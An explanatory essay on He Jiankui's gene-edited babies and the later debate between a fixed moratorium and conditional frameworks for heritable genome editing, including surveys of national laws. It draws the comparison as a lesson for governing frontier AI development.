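# Fixed moratoria and standing conditional frameworks: what the gene-edited baby debate teaches about restraining frontier AI

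## What did He Jiankui do, and why does the case matter for AI?

He Jiankui (family name He) is a Chinese biophysicist whose experiment led in 2018 to the first known births of children with edited genes. Scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment but disagreed about what should follow. Some called for a moratorium, an agreed stop for a stated period, after which the parties must renew, replace or drop it. Others preferred a standing framework, a lasting set of rules that allows a project only when a named body agrees that it meets stated conditions. AI developers and governments now face a similar choice between pausing work on stronger models for a time and letting it continue as long as evidence of safety keeps up.

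### Editing genes that children inherit

CRISPR is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. A guide molecule leads a cutting enzyme to the target. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or gains a few DNA letters, which can disable a gene.

When doctors edit somatic cells, such as blood cells, the change stays with one patient. US regulators approved a CRISPR treatment of this kind for sickle cell disease in 2023. Heritable editing, which clinicians also call germline editing, changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos that will be used to start a pregnancy, so the change can pass to later generations. Laboratories also edit embryos for research without starting a pregnancy, and most of the scientists discussed here accepted that work.

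### The experiment

He Jiankui targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein on white blood cells that HIV uses to enter them. Some people, mostly of European descent, carry a natural version of the gene, CCR5 delta 32, that lacks 32 DNA letters. Two copies give strong resistance to HIV, though Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, noted that certain strains can still infect people who have them.

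He Jiankui recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. The editing was meant to protect the children from infection later in life, since washing the sperm before fertilisation already prevents the father from infecting the child. According to Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’ behind the world’s first* (2019), he looked for couples who had suffered stigma because of HIV and wanted to spare their children the same.

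According to provincial investigators, the project began in June 2016. In March 2017 an application went to the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen, and the approval carried seven signatures. The committee's chair had once been a director of He Jiankui's sequencing company. After the scandal broke, the hospital denied that its committee had met on the matter and said it suspected forgery. Prosecutors later argued in court that the team had fabricated the approval certificate.

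An AIDS support group in Beijing helped find volunteers, and eight couples enrolled. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so other people took the blood tests in the volunteers' place, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). One couple withdrew, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant.

It is hard to judge how freely the couples agreed. The consent form called the project AIDS vaccine research. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of it all*, concluded that the team had not properly told the couples about safer ways to protect a child, and that the form did not address the possible effects of unintended edits. The couples also had no lawful route to fertility treatment in China, and the experiment offered them a way to get it.

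The public did not know about the work, but Ryan Ferrell, whom He Jiankui had hired to handle publicity, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected. Several objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent more than half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong and assumed that he had talked him out of it, but the trial was already well under way. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised the company, warned of the risk to the child and asked not to be kept informed. Science described these objections as private, and a journalist was the first to report the work publicly.

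The twins, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in October 2018. He Jiankui wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires authors to register clinical trials, so on 8 November he retroactively registered the trial in a Chinese public registry. A reporter found the entry, and the story came out on 25 November, as MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) recounts. He then announced the births in YouTube videos. Three days later he presented his data at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where he disclosed the second pregnancy.

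That pregnancy produced a third child, whose birth Chinese state media confirmed when they reported the trial verdict. In January 2026, He Jiankui told an interviewer that all three children were born healthy. *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来* (莫, 2026) reports that no independent institution has ever assessed them.

### What went wrong with the edits

Neither twin received the natural delta 32 version of CCR5. According to He Jiankui's data, Lulu had one normal copy of the gene and one copy missing 15 letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so this deletion removes five building blocks from the protein but leaves the rest of the gene readable, and the protein may still work. Nana had changes in both copies, but these were also new mutations. Nobody knew whether either would block HIV.

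Before the twins were born, the team could have tested whether the edits gave resistance to HIV. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist who reviewed the unpublished manuscript for MIT Technology Review's *China's CRISPR babies* (2019), pointed to a standard test in which the same edits are made in immune cells in a dish and the cells are then exposed to the virus. According to the manuscript, the team instead planned to test the twins' blood after the births.

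A second defect was mosaicism, in which different cells of one embryo end up with different edits. Kiran Musunuru, a cardiologist and gene-editing specialist, saw signs of it in both embryos and in Lulu's placenta. In MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019), Musunuru explained that testing the embryos could not rule it out, because the team tested only a few of the 200 to 300 cells in an embryo. The child grew from the untested cells, some of which may have carried no edit, or an unintended edit elsewhere in the genome. The problem reflects a limit of the method as well as He Jiankui's own failing, because testing every cell would destroy the embryo.

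Almost all of this evidence comes from He Jiankui's own slides and drafts. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, said he would not grant him the usual presumption of honesty. Musunuru had some confidence that the data were real because they looked to him too flawed for a hoax. That inference seems reasonable, though a blood test would be better evidence.

### Condemnation and punishment

More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a protest within about a day. The leading scientific response, the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), called the procedure irresponsible and listed its faults, including an inadequate medical reason and a lack of transparency. But it also said that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials of heritable editing, by which a better experiment might go ahead.

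China's government halted the team's work on 29 November 2018. In January 2019 the provincial investigators published their preliminary findings and He Jiankui's university dismissed him. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), as Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported. His colleague Zhang Renli was sentenced to two years, and another colleague, Qin Jinzhou, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty.

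### The rules he broke

Despite the verdict, sources disagree about whether Chinese law clearly forbade the experiment. The investigators said that regulations explicitly banned it. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) cites a national guideline on assisted reproduction that prohibits manipulating the genomes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. But Chen and colleagues found no rule that was both explicit and legally binding. They point to ethical principles that two ministries issued in 2003, which ruled out implanting a genetically modified embryo but lacked the force of law.

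China most likely had a prohibition but no penalty for breaking it. That would explain why prosecutors relied on Article 336 of the criminal code, under which the court convicted three people of practising medicine without a licence. China has since changed its criminal law. In a survey of 39 countries that Liu cites, 25 banned such editing by legislation and four by guidelines, nine had ambiguous rules and one was restrictive. Liu puts the maximum sentence for similar conduct at ten years in the United Kingdom and 20 in France.

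Besides the national rules, there was a series of statements by scientists. In April 2015 a group that had met in Napa, California, called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, after rumours that Chinese laboratories were editing embryos. That December the US, British and Chinese academies held the first international summit on human gene editing. Its 12-member organising committee issued the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), which was later widely quoted.

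The committee supported laboratory research, including research on embryos, as long as nobody used the edited cells to start a pregnancy. It said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use unless and until researchers had resolved the relevant safety and efficacy issues and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed application was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee said that no proposal met these tests in 2015, and it asked for the question to be revisited regularly.

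In 2017 a committee of the US academies went further and concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria. He Jiankui later claimed to have met such criteria.

### Two tools, four features

The word "moratorium" caused confusion in this debate, partly because people used it for any kind of ban. In Scientific American's *CRISPR-Edited Babies Arrived, and Regulators Are Still Racing to Catch Up*, Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US drug regulator who co-chaired a World Health Organization committee on genome editing, asked who has the authority to impose a moratorium and how anyone would enforce it or decide that it was over. Her questions apply equally to a standing framework, and four features are enough to distinguish one from a moratorium.

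| Feature | Moratorium | Standing framework |
|---|---|---|
| What is allowed by default | Nothing within the defined activity, for anyone, until the period ends | Nothing without approval, but approved projects go ahead |
| Who must prove what | Those who want a longer stop must make the case for renewal | Each applicant must show that a project meets the conditions |
| Who can lift the restriction | Whoever declared it, for the whole field at once | The named body, one project at a time |
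| Whether it expires | Yes, on a stated date | No, it lasts until someone repeals or amends it |

The second and fourth rows matter most when people fail to agree. The activity is allowed again if a moratorium expires without agreement to renew it, but stays forbidden if the members of a licensing body cannot agree. A moratorium is therefore stricter than licensing while it runs, but may be weaker afterwards.

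Real proposals mix fixed moratoria with conditional frameworks. A moratorium can last until a framework is ready, and a framework whose conditions no applicant can meet is in effect a ban with no end date. The best-known call for a moratorium after the scandal, made in March 2019, combined a moratorium of perhaps five years with conditions that countries would have to meet afterwards.

Like a standing conditional framework, the 2015 summit statement set conditions and had no expiry date. But it had no legal force and named no body to decide whether a project had met the conditions, so a determined scientist could decide that for himself.

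### The AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust repeatedly during training until the model predicts text or completes tasks well.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion word fragments of training data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training on that scale requires a large data centre, which is why many proposals for restraint include a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a developer may use.

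Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which can speed up progress at each round. If the rounds get shorter, a decision to stop may come too late, and a pause of fixed length may hold back much more progress in one year than in another.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that a model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Supporting claims each have their own evidence, such as test results or attempts by experts to break the safeguards. A reviewer looks for the weakest step in the argument. In a standing framework for AI, a safety case would serve roughly the same purpose as laboratory and animal data in an application for a clinical trial.

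### Why people compare the two fields

In both fields a small group of experts builds the technology and also advises on its rules, and being first brings fame or money. One party that breaks ranks can affect people everywhere. The 2015 committee observed that altered genes would be hard to remove from the population and would not stay within one country. A dangerous model raises much the same worry once its weights have been copied. But heritable editing has an obvious step to police, the transfer of an edited embryo to a womb, and it would at present help only a few families. AI development has no single step like that, and a very large number of people already pay for its products.

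## What did the moratorium and the conditional framework each propose?

In March 2019, less than four months after news of the twins broke, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues) called for a worldwide stop to all clinical uses of heritable editing. Its 18 authors came from seven countries and included Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, two of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, and Paul Berg, who had helped bring about the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA.

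The US academies, the organisers of the 2018 summit, an international commission and a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) each wrote part of the conditional framework between 2017 and 2021. Hardly anyone on either side thought that trials should start in 2019. The two sides disagreed about what should happen in the meantime and who would decide when trials could start.

### Five years, then conditions

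The proposed moratorium covered only the use of edited sperm, eggs or embryos to start a pregnancy. Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* reported that laboratories could go on editing embryos as long as nobody implanted them. Doctors could also go on editing patients' somatic cells.

According to European Scientist's *Scientists call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing*, Lander and colleagues wanted each country to pledge voluntarily that it would allow no heritable editing unless a use met certain requirements. They did not ask for a treaty. Treaties take years, and a voluntary pledge has the advantage that a government can make it without waiting for the others. But nobody could penalise a country that refused to pledge or later abandoned its pledge, and each country would decide how long its moratorium should last.

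The authors suggested a moratorium of about five years. Eric Lander, the president of the Broad Institute, explained in BioCentury's *Talk less, do more* (2019) that they thought the field would need about that long to solve the technical safety problems, work through the other issues and set up a system of governance.

After the fixed period a country could allow a specific use, but only by going through several steps, which the review article *Genome editing with the CRISPR‐Cas system* lists:

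1. It gives public notice of the use it has in mind.
2. It discusses the purpose of that use internationally.
3. It evaluates openly whether the use is justified.
4. It establishes that there is broad consensus within its own society that the use is appropriate.

The fourth step applied no matter how well a use did on the other steps. Countries could reach different answers, but Lander and colleagues wanted each country to proceed openly and did not want individual scientists or clinics to decide.

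The word "moratorium" describes only the first of two stages. For about five years, governments refuse every application. After that, each national government judges whether a proposed use meets certain conditions. This second stage keeps heritable editing from becoming permissible by default when the five years end, but only to the extent that governments keep the voluntary pledge on which both stages depend.

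### The conditional route, 2017 to 2021

*Human Genome Editing* (2017), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, set ten conditions for trials of heritable editing. Trials needed caution, the committee wrote, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited". Four of the conditions restrict what a trial may attempt. There must be no reasonable alternative, and the edit must prevent a serious disease. It must also target a gene that researchers have convincingly shown to cause that disease or strongly predispose people to it, and turn the gene into a version that is common in the population and associated with ordinary health. The other six concern evidence and supervision, including follow-up over several generations, continuing public input and reliable safeguards against a spread to other uses. The committee acknowledged that some people thought the safeguards condition was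 impossible to meet. It wrote that heritable editing would not be permissible if that proved true of any of the conditions.

The list clearly excludes He Jiankui's experiment, despite what he later claimed. His embryos had no inherited disease, and he set out to disable a working gene, whereas the committee wanted trials to repair a faulty one.

In a statement published by the National Academies, the organisers of the 2018 summit called for a "translational pathway" but said little about what it would contain. They wanted standards for preclinical evidence and for the accuracy of edits, a way to assess whether clinicians were competent to run trials, enforceable rules of professional conduct, and partnerships with patients. They also asked for a permanent international forum and a registry of planned and ongoing experiments. Some scientists had hoped for a global moratorium instead, according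 to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

When the moratorium proposal appeared a few months later, the heads of the US academies and Britain's Royal Society replied in the same issue of *Nature*. Science News counted their letter as support. But judging from BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, its main news was that the academies were already leading an international commission on the scientific and ethical issues, while WHO assembled its own committee.

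That commission had members from ten countries, and its report, the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), is the most detailed statement of the conditional route. The commission largely confined itself to the science and left each country to decide whether to allow heritable editing at all. Its first recommendation was that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers have clearly shown that they can reliably make precise changes in human embryos without causing unwanted ones.

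The commission then sorted possible uses into six categories, because it thought that no single pathway could serve them all.

| Category | Use | Did the commission see a responsible pathway in 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| A | All of a couple's children would inherit a serious single-gene disease | Yes |
| B | Some of their children would inherit such a disease | Only in a very small set of cases |
| C | Less serious single-gene conditions | No |
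| D | Diseases that many genes influence | No |
| E | Other uses, including enhancement | No |
| F | Single-gene conditions that cause infertility | No |

The limit within category B is based on the alternative that most couples have, preimplantation genetic testing, in which a clinic tests embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and transfers only those without the disease. The commission would consider editing if a couple could expect at most 25% of their embryos to be free of the disease and had already tried at least one cycle of testing without success. Two healthy carriers of a recessive disease, who each have one faulty copy of a gene, fall well outside the limit. Each passes on the faulty copy half the time, so only a quarter of their embryos get two faulty copies and the other three quarters are unaffected. If both parents have one copy of a dominant disease gene, where a single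 copy is enough to cause illness, only a quarter of their embryos are unaffected, so they just meet the 25% limit.

The commission also wanted assurance that no child would come from an embryo that had gone through editing needlessly, because that child would bear the risks without any possible benefit. For couples in category B, that means identifying the affected embryos before editing or excluding the unaffected ones afterwards. The commission said someone would first have to develop reliable methods for doing this.

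Before the first pregnancy, researchers would have to study a substantial number of edited embryos in the laboratory and show that they could produce and select embryos with the intended edit and no other change at the target, no more new variants elsewhere than comparable unedited embryos have, no sign of mosaicism, and no more errors in chromosome number than ordinary IVF produces. Comparing edited embryos with unedited ones and with ordinary IVF seems sensible, because embryos acquire some new mutations without any editing and a requirement of none would be impossible to meet.

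In treatment, the clinic would grow each edited embryo to the blastocyst stage, at about five days, and check the edit in a few cells. As the case of Lulu and Nana showed, this biopsy cannot rule out mosaicism in the rest of the embryo. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the laboratory studies, where researchers can take embryos apart completely.

The commission also listed what a country needs before it considers any use, such as case-by-case review of the science and ethics, public notice of proposed uses, and penalties for breaking the rules. A country that could not meet all the conditions should allow no use. Internationally, the commission proposed two new advisory bodies and a channel for reporting concerns about research that broke the guidelines. An International Scientific Advisory Panel would judge whether the evidence met the preclinical requirements. The second body,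 with members from well beyond science and medicine, would make recommendations before anyone moved on to a new class of use. National regulators would still make the final decisions.

WHO's 18-member committee worked only on governance because safety was outside its remit. *Human Genome Editing* (2021), its governance framework, gives governments questions to answer and sets no thresholds. If a country forbids heritable editing, what are the penalties, how will anyone find out about violations, and can a researcher avoid punishment by working abroad? If the country allows it, who has the skill to review applications, who pays when a mother or child suffers harm, and who will follow the health of later generations? The committee did not take a side on moratoria, but it thought a moratorium was more useful if it came with stated reasons and either milestones for lifting it or an expiry date.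 An expiry date prevents a moratorium from continuing only because nobody knows who has the authority to end it.

### Which of the proposed bodies exist

WHO launched the registry in August 2019 as a pilot that collects entries from existing clinical trial registries. WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry* describes a second phase that would add laboratory research on embryos. The WHO committee called failure to register a "fundamental violation" of responsible science, but it had no way to punish researchers who didn't register. The system also depends on what researchers choose to file, and He Jiankui did not register his trial until after the twins were born.

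The committee's companion volume of recommendations, WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), also warns that clinics selling unproven stem cell treatments had entered them in trial registries to make them look legitimate. The committee therefore wanted proof of ethics approval before a trial was listed, and a small group of experts to flag worrying entries. UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reported that WHO would convene such a group to consider next steps and would start work on a confidential channel for reporting misconduct.

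Neither the International Scientific Advisory Panel nor the body for new classes of use appears to have been created. WHO's committee also considered a permanent international governance body. It looked at several models, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and found that each would cost considerably more than anyone was then spending on the international governance of gene editing. It instead recommended an "ongoing international process" and a review of its own recommendations, to begin within three years. By 2021 the conditional route had detailed criteria, but little more than a pilot registry for applying them internationally.

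### One couple, two requests

A hypothetical couple both have beta-thalassaemia, a serious blood disease caused by inheriting a faulty copy of one gene from each parent. Neither has a working copy to pass on, so all their embryos will have the disease and embryo testing cannot help them. They live in a country with a competent regulator and no permanent ban. They ask a clinic for gene editing in the third year after the proposals, and again in the seventh.

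Under the 2019 proposal, the clinic turns the couple away in year 3 without looking at their case, even if laboratories solved the safety problems the year before. By year 7 the fixed stop has ended, but the couple can have the treatment only if their government has already given notice of this use, discussed it internationally, evaluated it and found that the public supports it. If these steps take two years, the government has to begin them as soon as the stop ends.

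Under the 2020 pathway, the regulator does look at the case in year 3. The couple clearly falls into category A, so the regulator asks whether the country has decided after public debate to allow this kind of use, and whether the laboratory evidence meets the thresholds. If anything is missing, it refuses and can tell the couple what is missing. If nothing is missing, the clinic edits the couple's embryos at the one-cell stage, tests them at about five days and transfers one, and doctors follow the resulting child into adulthood. In year 7 the regulator asks the same questions again, and the time that has passed does not in itself affect the decision.

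| Situation | 2019 proposal | 2020 pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3, safety evidence incomplete | No | No |
| Year 3, evidence complete, country in favour | No | Yes |
| Year 7, safety evidence incomplete | No | No |
| Year 7, evidence complete, country divided | No | No |
| Year 7, evidence complete, country in favour | Yes, after notice and consultation | Yes |

The moratorium and the conditional framework lead to different outcomes only if the science succeeds early. In that case, the moratorium makes the couple wait several more years, by which time they may no longer be able to have children. But it also protects against a regulator that is too easily convinced. If the regulator wrongly approved editing in year 3, a child could be born with harmful edits. The moratorium prevents this whatever the regulator thinks of the evidence.

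As a rough check against real dates, if year 1 had begun in March 2019, year 7 would have ended in March 2026. A few months later, Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, welcomed a preprint from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University on base editing of human embryos. Base editing changes single DNA letters without cutting through both strands. But according to the headline of a June 2026 article in Chemical & Engineering News, which the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT) lists among its press mentions, the method fixes some mutations and creates others. That does not meet the commission's first recommendation, so the couple would have been refused both times under either the moratorium or the framework.

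The case also shows why the definition of "alternative" matters. US regulators have approved somatic gene therapies for beta-thalassaemia, so doctors might be able to treat the child after birth. The 2017 committee required the "absence of reasonable alternatives" but did not say whether such treatment counts as an alternative. A critical commentary, *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, cited this condition as an example of the report's vagueness. The 2020 commission was more exact, asking only whether the couple had another way to have a genetically related child without the disease. The availability of later treatment, donor eggs, donor sperm or adoption would therefore not disqualify them.

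### The case against a fixed date

In *A case against a moratorium on germline gene editing*, the bioethicist Schaefer (2019) called a moratorium blunt and its length arbitrary, because scientists in 2019 could not be sure that the method would still be unfit for use in 2024. He argued that a more flexible framework could adapt as the science and public opinion changed. He also warned that people in the 30 or so countries that already prohibited heritable editing might think a permanent ban would lapse after five years. He accepted that a moratorium could do some good in countries with no prohibition.

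Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, made almost the opposite complaint, telling BioCentury that a moratorium was "of indefinite length" and offered no pathway to responsible use. Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire of Dalhousie University replied in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* that this was something of a straw man. They were right about the text, since the proposal has a suggested length and a second stage. Doudna's worry makes more sense as a prediction about politics, because a government comfortable with its ban can always renew it.

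Hindsight suggests that the five years Lander and colleagues proposed was not too long. The moratorium would have ended in March 2024, and more than two years later embryo editing was still introducing unwanted changes, so the moratorium would not have kept a safe treatment from anyone.

BioCentury's editors objected, more persuasively, that nothing would happen during the five years to make editing safer. The proposal came with no money, and nobody had agreed who would do the experiments or who would judge them. The editors wanted a well-funded international programme of laboratories, modelled on the space station, to work out what "safe" would mean. But this criticism applies equally to the conditional route, because the 2020 commission wrote demanding thresholds with no programme for meeting them.

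### Who has to agree

The 2015 summit committee had asked for "broad societal consensus" before any clinical use. The 2017 committee asked instead for continuing public participation, which is easier to arrange and doesn't bind anyone to the result. Lander and colleagues again required consensus, but within each country. The 2020 commission wanted widespread public engagement and approval. None of them specified a test for whether these conditions had been met, such as a referendum or a vote in parliament. WHO's committee also noted that people who set social preconditions in the debate over moratoria did not always explain how to measure them.

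Kaan, Xafis and colleagues, in *Germline genome editing* (2021), objected to the idea of societal consensus itself. They wrote that the phrase wrongly suggests all of society can take part, when poverty and other disadvantages keep much of the world out of the conversation. Schaefer turned the requirement against its proponents by asking why a decision to stop shouldn't need broad consensus if a decision to go ahead does. Even leading scientists disagreed, and a ban also affects people who might benefit from the research.

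The obvious reply is that a mistaken edit may pass to a child's descendants, whereas a mistaken delay can be corrected later. Schaefer anticipated part of this objection and answered that the risks to society would be large only if editing spread quickly, which careful regulation could prevent. His answer addresses the risk to society but does little to address the risk to the first edited children, which is largely why people argue for a presumption against editing.

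Getz and Dellaire were more hopeful about consulting the public. They pointed to Kevin Esvelt, who wants to release mice edited to resist Lyme disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. He consulted the local communities from the start and helped them set up a steering committee with the power to decide. The model is attractive for an island, but it is much harder to see who would sit on such a committee for a change to the human germline. *A Reset for Bioethics*, a statement from the Global Observatory for Genome Editing by Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues, also called for correcting the shortcomings of earlier deliberation. Baylis, the second author of the 2019 proposal, co-wrote it.

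### "Whether" and "how"

Alta Charo, a law professor who had served on the 2018 summit committee, thought the moratorium proposal added nothing of substance. She told Science News that "only a dictionary" separated it from the earlier reports. Berg conceded that the difference was mostly semantic but thought the word "moratorium" mattered. People disagree about whether a clearer word would have stopped He Jiankui.

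Charo was largely right about the second stage, since its conditions resemble those of 2017 and 2018, but she overlooked the first, in which no application can succeed. In comments under his essay, Getz argued that there was a further difference. Lander and colleagues had left open whether anyone should ever edit the germline, whereas the 2018 organisers, by calling for a pathway, had moved on to how it should be done. Another commenter complained that the organisers' approach lets the public discuss only the details.

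There is some evidence of such a drift. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of position statements, cites the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion moved after 2015 from treating heritable editing as impermissible while the risks were unknown to treating it as permissible once they were known. Both positions forbid the same things today, but under the second, measuring the risk accurately is enough to make editing permissible, and moral objections unrelated to risk no longer count.

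The 2020 commission tried to address this worry. It wrote that the existence of a responsible pathway does not mean that a clinical use should go ahead, and it took no position on whether countries should permit one. The question did shift towards "how", but the commission's pathway was narrower than the 2017 conditions, which covered serious diseases in general, including those to which a gene only predisposes people. The commission restricted first uses to single-gene diseases and to couples with no other option, or almost none.

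It is still reasonable to worry that setting thresholds creates momentum toward approval. Once laboratories have spent years meeting them, a government will find it awkward to say it was never going to approve the work. The 2019 proposal carries some of the same risk. BioCentury's editors placed it in the camp that sees a place for heritable editing because it called for a moratorium and not a ban.

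### A consensus that adapts

Kaan, Schaefer and colleagues rejected both a moratorium and early legislation. They doubted that a moratorium could bind sovereign states, and expected researchers to move to the countries with the loosest rules. They thought national laws would have the same problem and might also lock in an immature view, because a law on such a divisive subject is as hard to amend as to pass. A treaty might be out of date by the time enough countries had ratified it. When the United Nations tried to agree on human cloning, many of the countries that refused to sign already had scientists working in the field, while others based their position on religious views.

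Kaan and colleagues' alternative was an "informed adaptive consensus". Scientists, clinicians, ethicists and others close to the work would agree internationally on what is currently acceptable, and would revise the agreement as knowledge grew. It would have no legal force, but journals could refuse to publish work that breached it, funders and universities could withhold support, and fertility clinics and biotechnology companies could decline to offer the service. Once expert opinion had matured, governments could write the consensus into law. Kaan and colleagues cited the international guideline on good clinical practice, which began as a consensus document and is now part of the regulations of most technologically advanced countries.

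The idea has a reasonable answer to the charge of rigidity, but parts of the argument are weak. Kaan and colleagues wrote that a moratorium would halt an area of science, although the 2019 proposal expressly exempted laboratory research. Their fear that stigma and paperwork might discourage researchers in neighbouring fields was better founded.

He Jiankui's case is also awkward for them. Expert consensus already opposed clinical use in 2018, but neither *Nature*'s registration rule nor the people outside his team who knew of his plans prevented the births. WHO's committee supported professional self-regulation as one tool among many, but warned that people who set their own standards may have a stake in the work and may be lenient with colleagues who break the rules.

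### From five years to ten

In May 2025, different backers revived the idea of a fixed moratorium. ISCT (2025), the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy jointly called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The call followed a conference in Washington that March, according to the Alliance's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). The call has no legal force, and BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* described it as guidance for national legislatures.

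The 2025 call for a 10-year moratorium is better read as a new proposal than as an extension of the 2019 moratorium, which is how Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* presented it, because the signatories had changed as well as the length. In 2019, 18 people signed in their own names. In 2025 the signatories were organisations that represent the somatic gene therapy field, including its companies, and they have an interest in keeping that field separate from heritable editing. Foong makes this connection when summarising the call in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, warning that premature ventures must not undermine the progress of somatic treatments. The societies know a good deal about safety, and their interest does not make them wrong about it.

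The reasons had also changed. Lander and colleagues wanted time to settle safety and governance, and left medical need for a country to weigh afterwards. The societies also cited poor evidence of safety and the lack of ethical agreement, but they gave the small number of medical uses as a further reason for stopping at all, and pointed out that other therapies were advancing quickly. On that view, the couple with beta-thalassaemia has a weaker case every year, because better treatment for sick children reduces the need for editing even if editing becomes safe.

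In November 2025, after news that companies were trying to make heritable editing respectable, the societies repeated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. They rejected the claim that the technology was ready and asked for enforceable global governance, which goes further than the voluntary pledges of 2019.

In August 2026, after the new results on base editing, Smith and Hunt (2026) restated the case in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, arguing against any use of heritable editing for "at least the next 10 years" on grounds of medical need, safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Ten years from the first call would end in May 2035, while ten years from the restatement would end in August 2036 at the earliest. If each restatement starts a new ten years, the moratorium has no fixed end,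 and anyone who wants to lift it will have to argue from evidence, much as an applicant does under the conditional framework.

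## What did countries do about heritable editing after 2018?

No government seems to have made the pledge that Lander and colleagues asked for in 2019, although Scientific American reported that the US National Institutes of Health backed their proposal, as did the European societies for human genetics and for reproductive medicine. In April 2019, 62 scientists and industry representatives asked the US health secretary, Alex Azar, to take the lead on a binding global moratorium, but he had not replied six months later. WHO was the most likely body to organise national pledges, but it did not call for a moratorium. In July 2019 its director-general said only that regulators everywhere should allow no further work in this area until they had properly considered the implications.

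The conditional framework fared little better. No country is on record as approving a use of heritable editing under the 2020 commission's pathway. The review WHO's committee had requested had not appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026). Most governments kept their existing laws, and a few tightened theirs.

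### Counting the laws

Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) give the fullest count of those laws in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They searched for legislation, regulations, guidelines, professional codes and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They then sorted the countries by what the wording of these documents allowed, treating heritable editing separately from laboratory editing that never leads to a pregnancy. One of them set out the results in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*.

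| Policy in the 96 countries | Heritable editing | Laboratory editing only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 6 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| No policy on this point | 18 | 56 |

Of the 78 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 prohibited it. Two of the study's four authors worked at the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group. One of them, Darnovsky, argued from these numbers in the Center's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that a global agreement "could be within reach".

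Readers can check the count against the passages reproduced in Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues' *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* (2020), which show that the prohibitions differ a good deal in strength. Canada makes it an offence to alter a human cell or embryo so that descendants can inherit the change. Benin counts as prohibiting heritable editing because its 2015 law forbids every method of assisted procreation that it doesn't mention. Panama punishes changes to human genes with two to six years in prison, unless the purpose is to remove or reduce a genetic defect or serious illness. A doctor there could argue that the exception covers the medical uses most scientists would want to try first.

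When a critic questioned their classifications, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) replied in *Response to Levrier* that they had sorted countries by the text of their policies and had not tried to predict how a court or legislature might treat a future case. That is a fair way to do a survey, but lawyers may still dispute the law of a country in the "prohibited" row.

The survey is also poor evidence of a wave of new bans. The number of countries reported to outlaw heritable editing rose from about 30 in 2019 news reports to 75 in the survey a year later. But Baylis and colleagues had examined more than twice as many countries as any earlier study, and many of the laws they found were years old. They promised to keep their tables up to date, but in 2024 Baylis and Hasson were still citing the 2020 survey for the claim that more than 70 countries prohibited heritable editing and none explicitly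 permitted it.

### A treaty and a budget rider

The Oviedo Convention is a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine. Article 13 allows interventions in the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. By 2020, 29 European countries had joined. The treaty binds governments, which must set penalties in their own law, so the penalty a scientist faces depends on the country. Britain and Germany never joined but have their own bans. Russia, China and the United States have not joined either.

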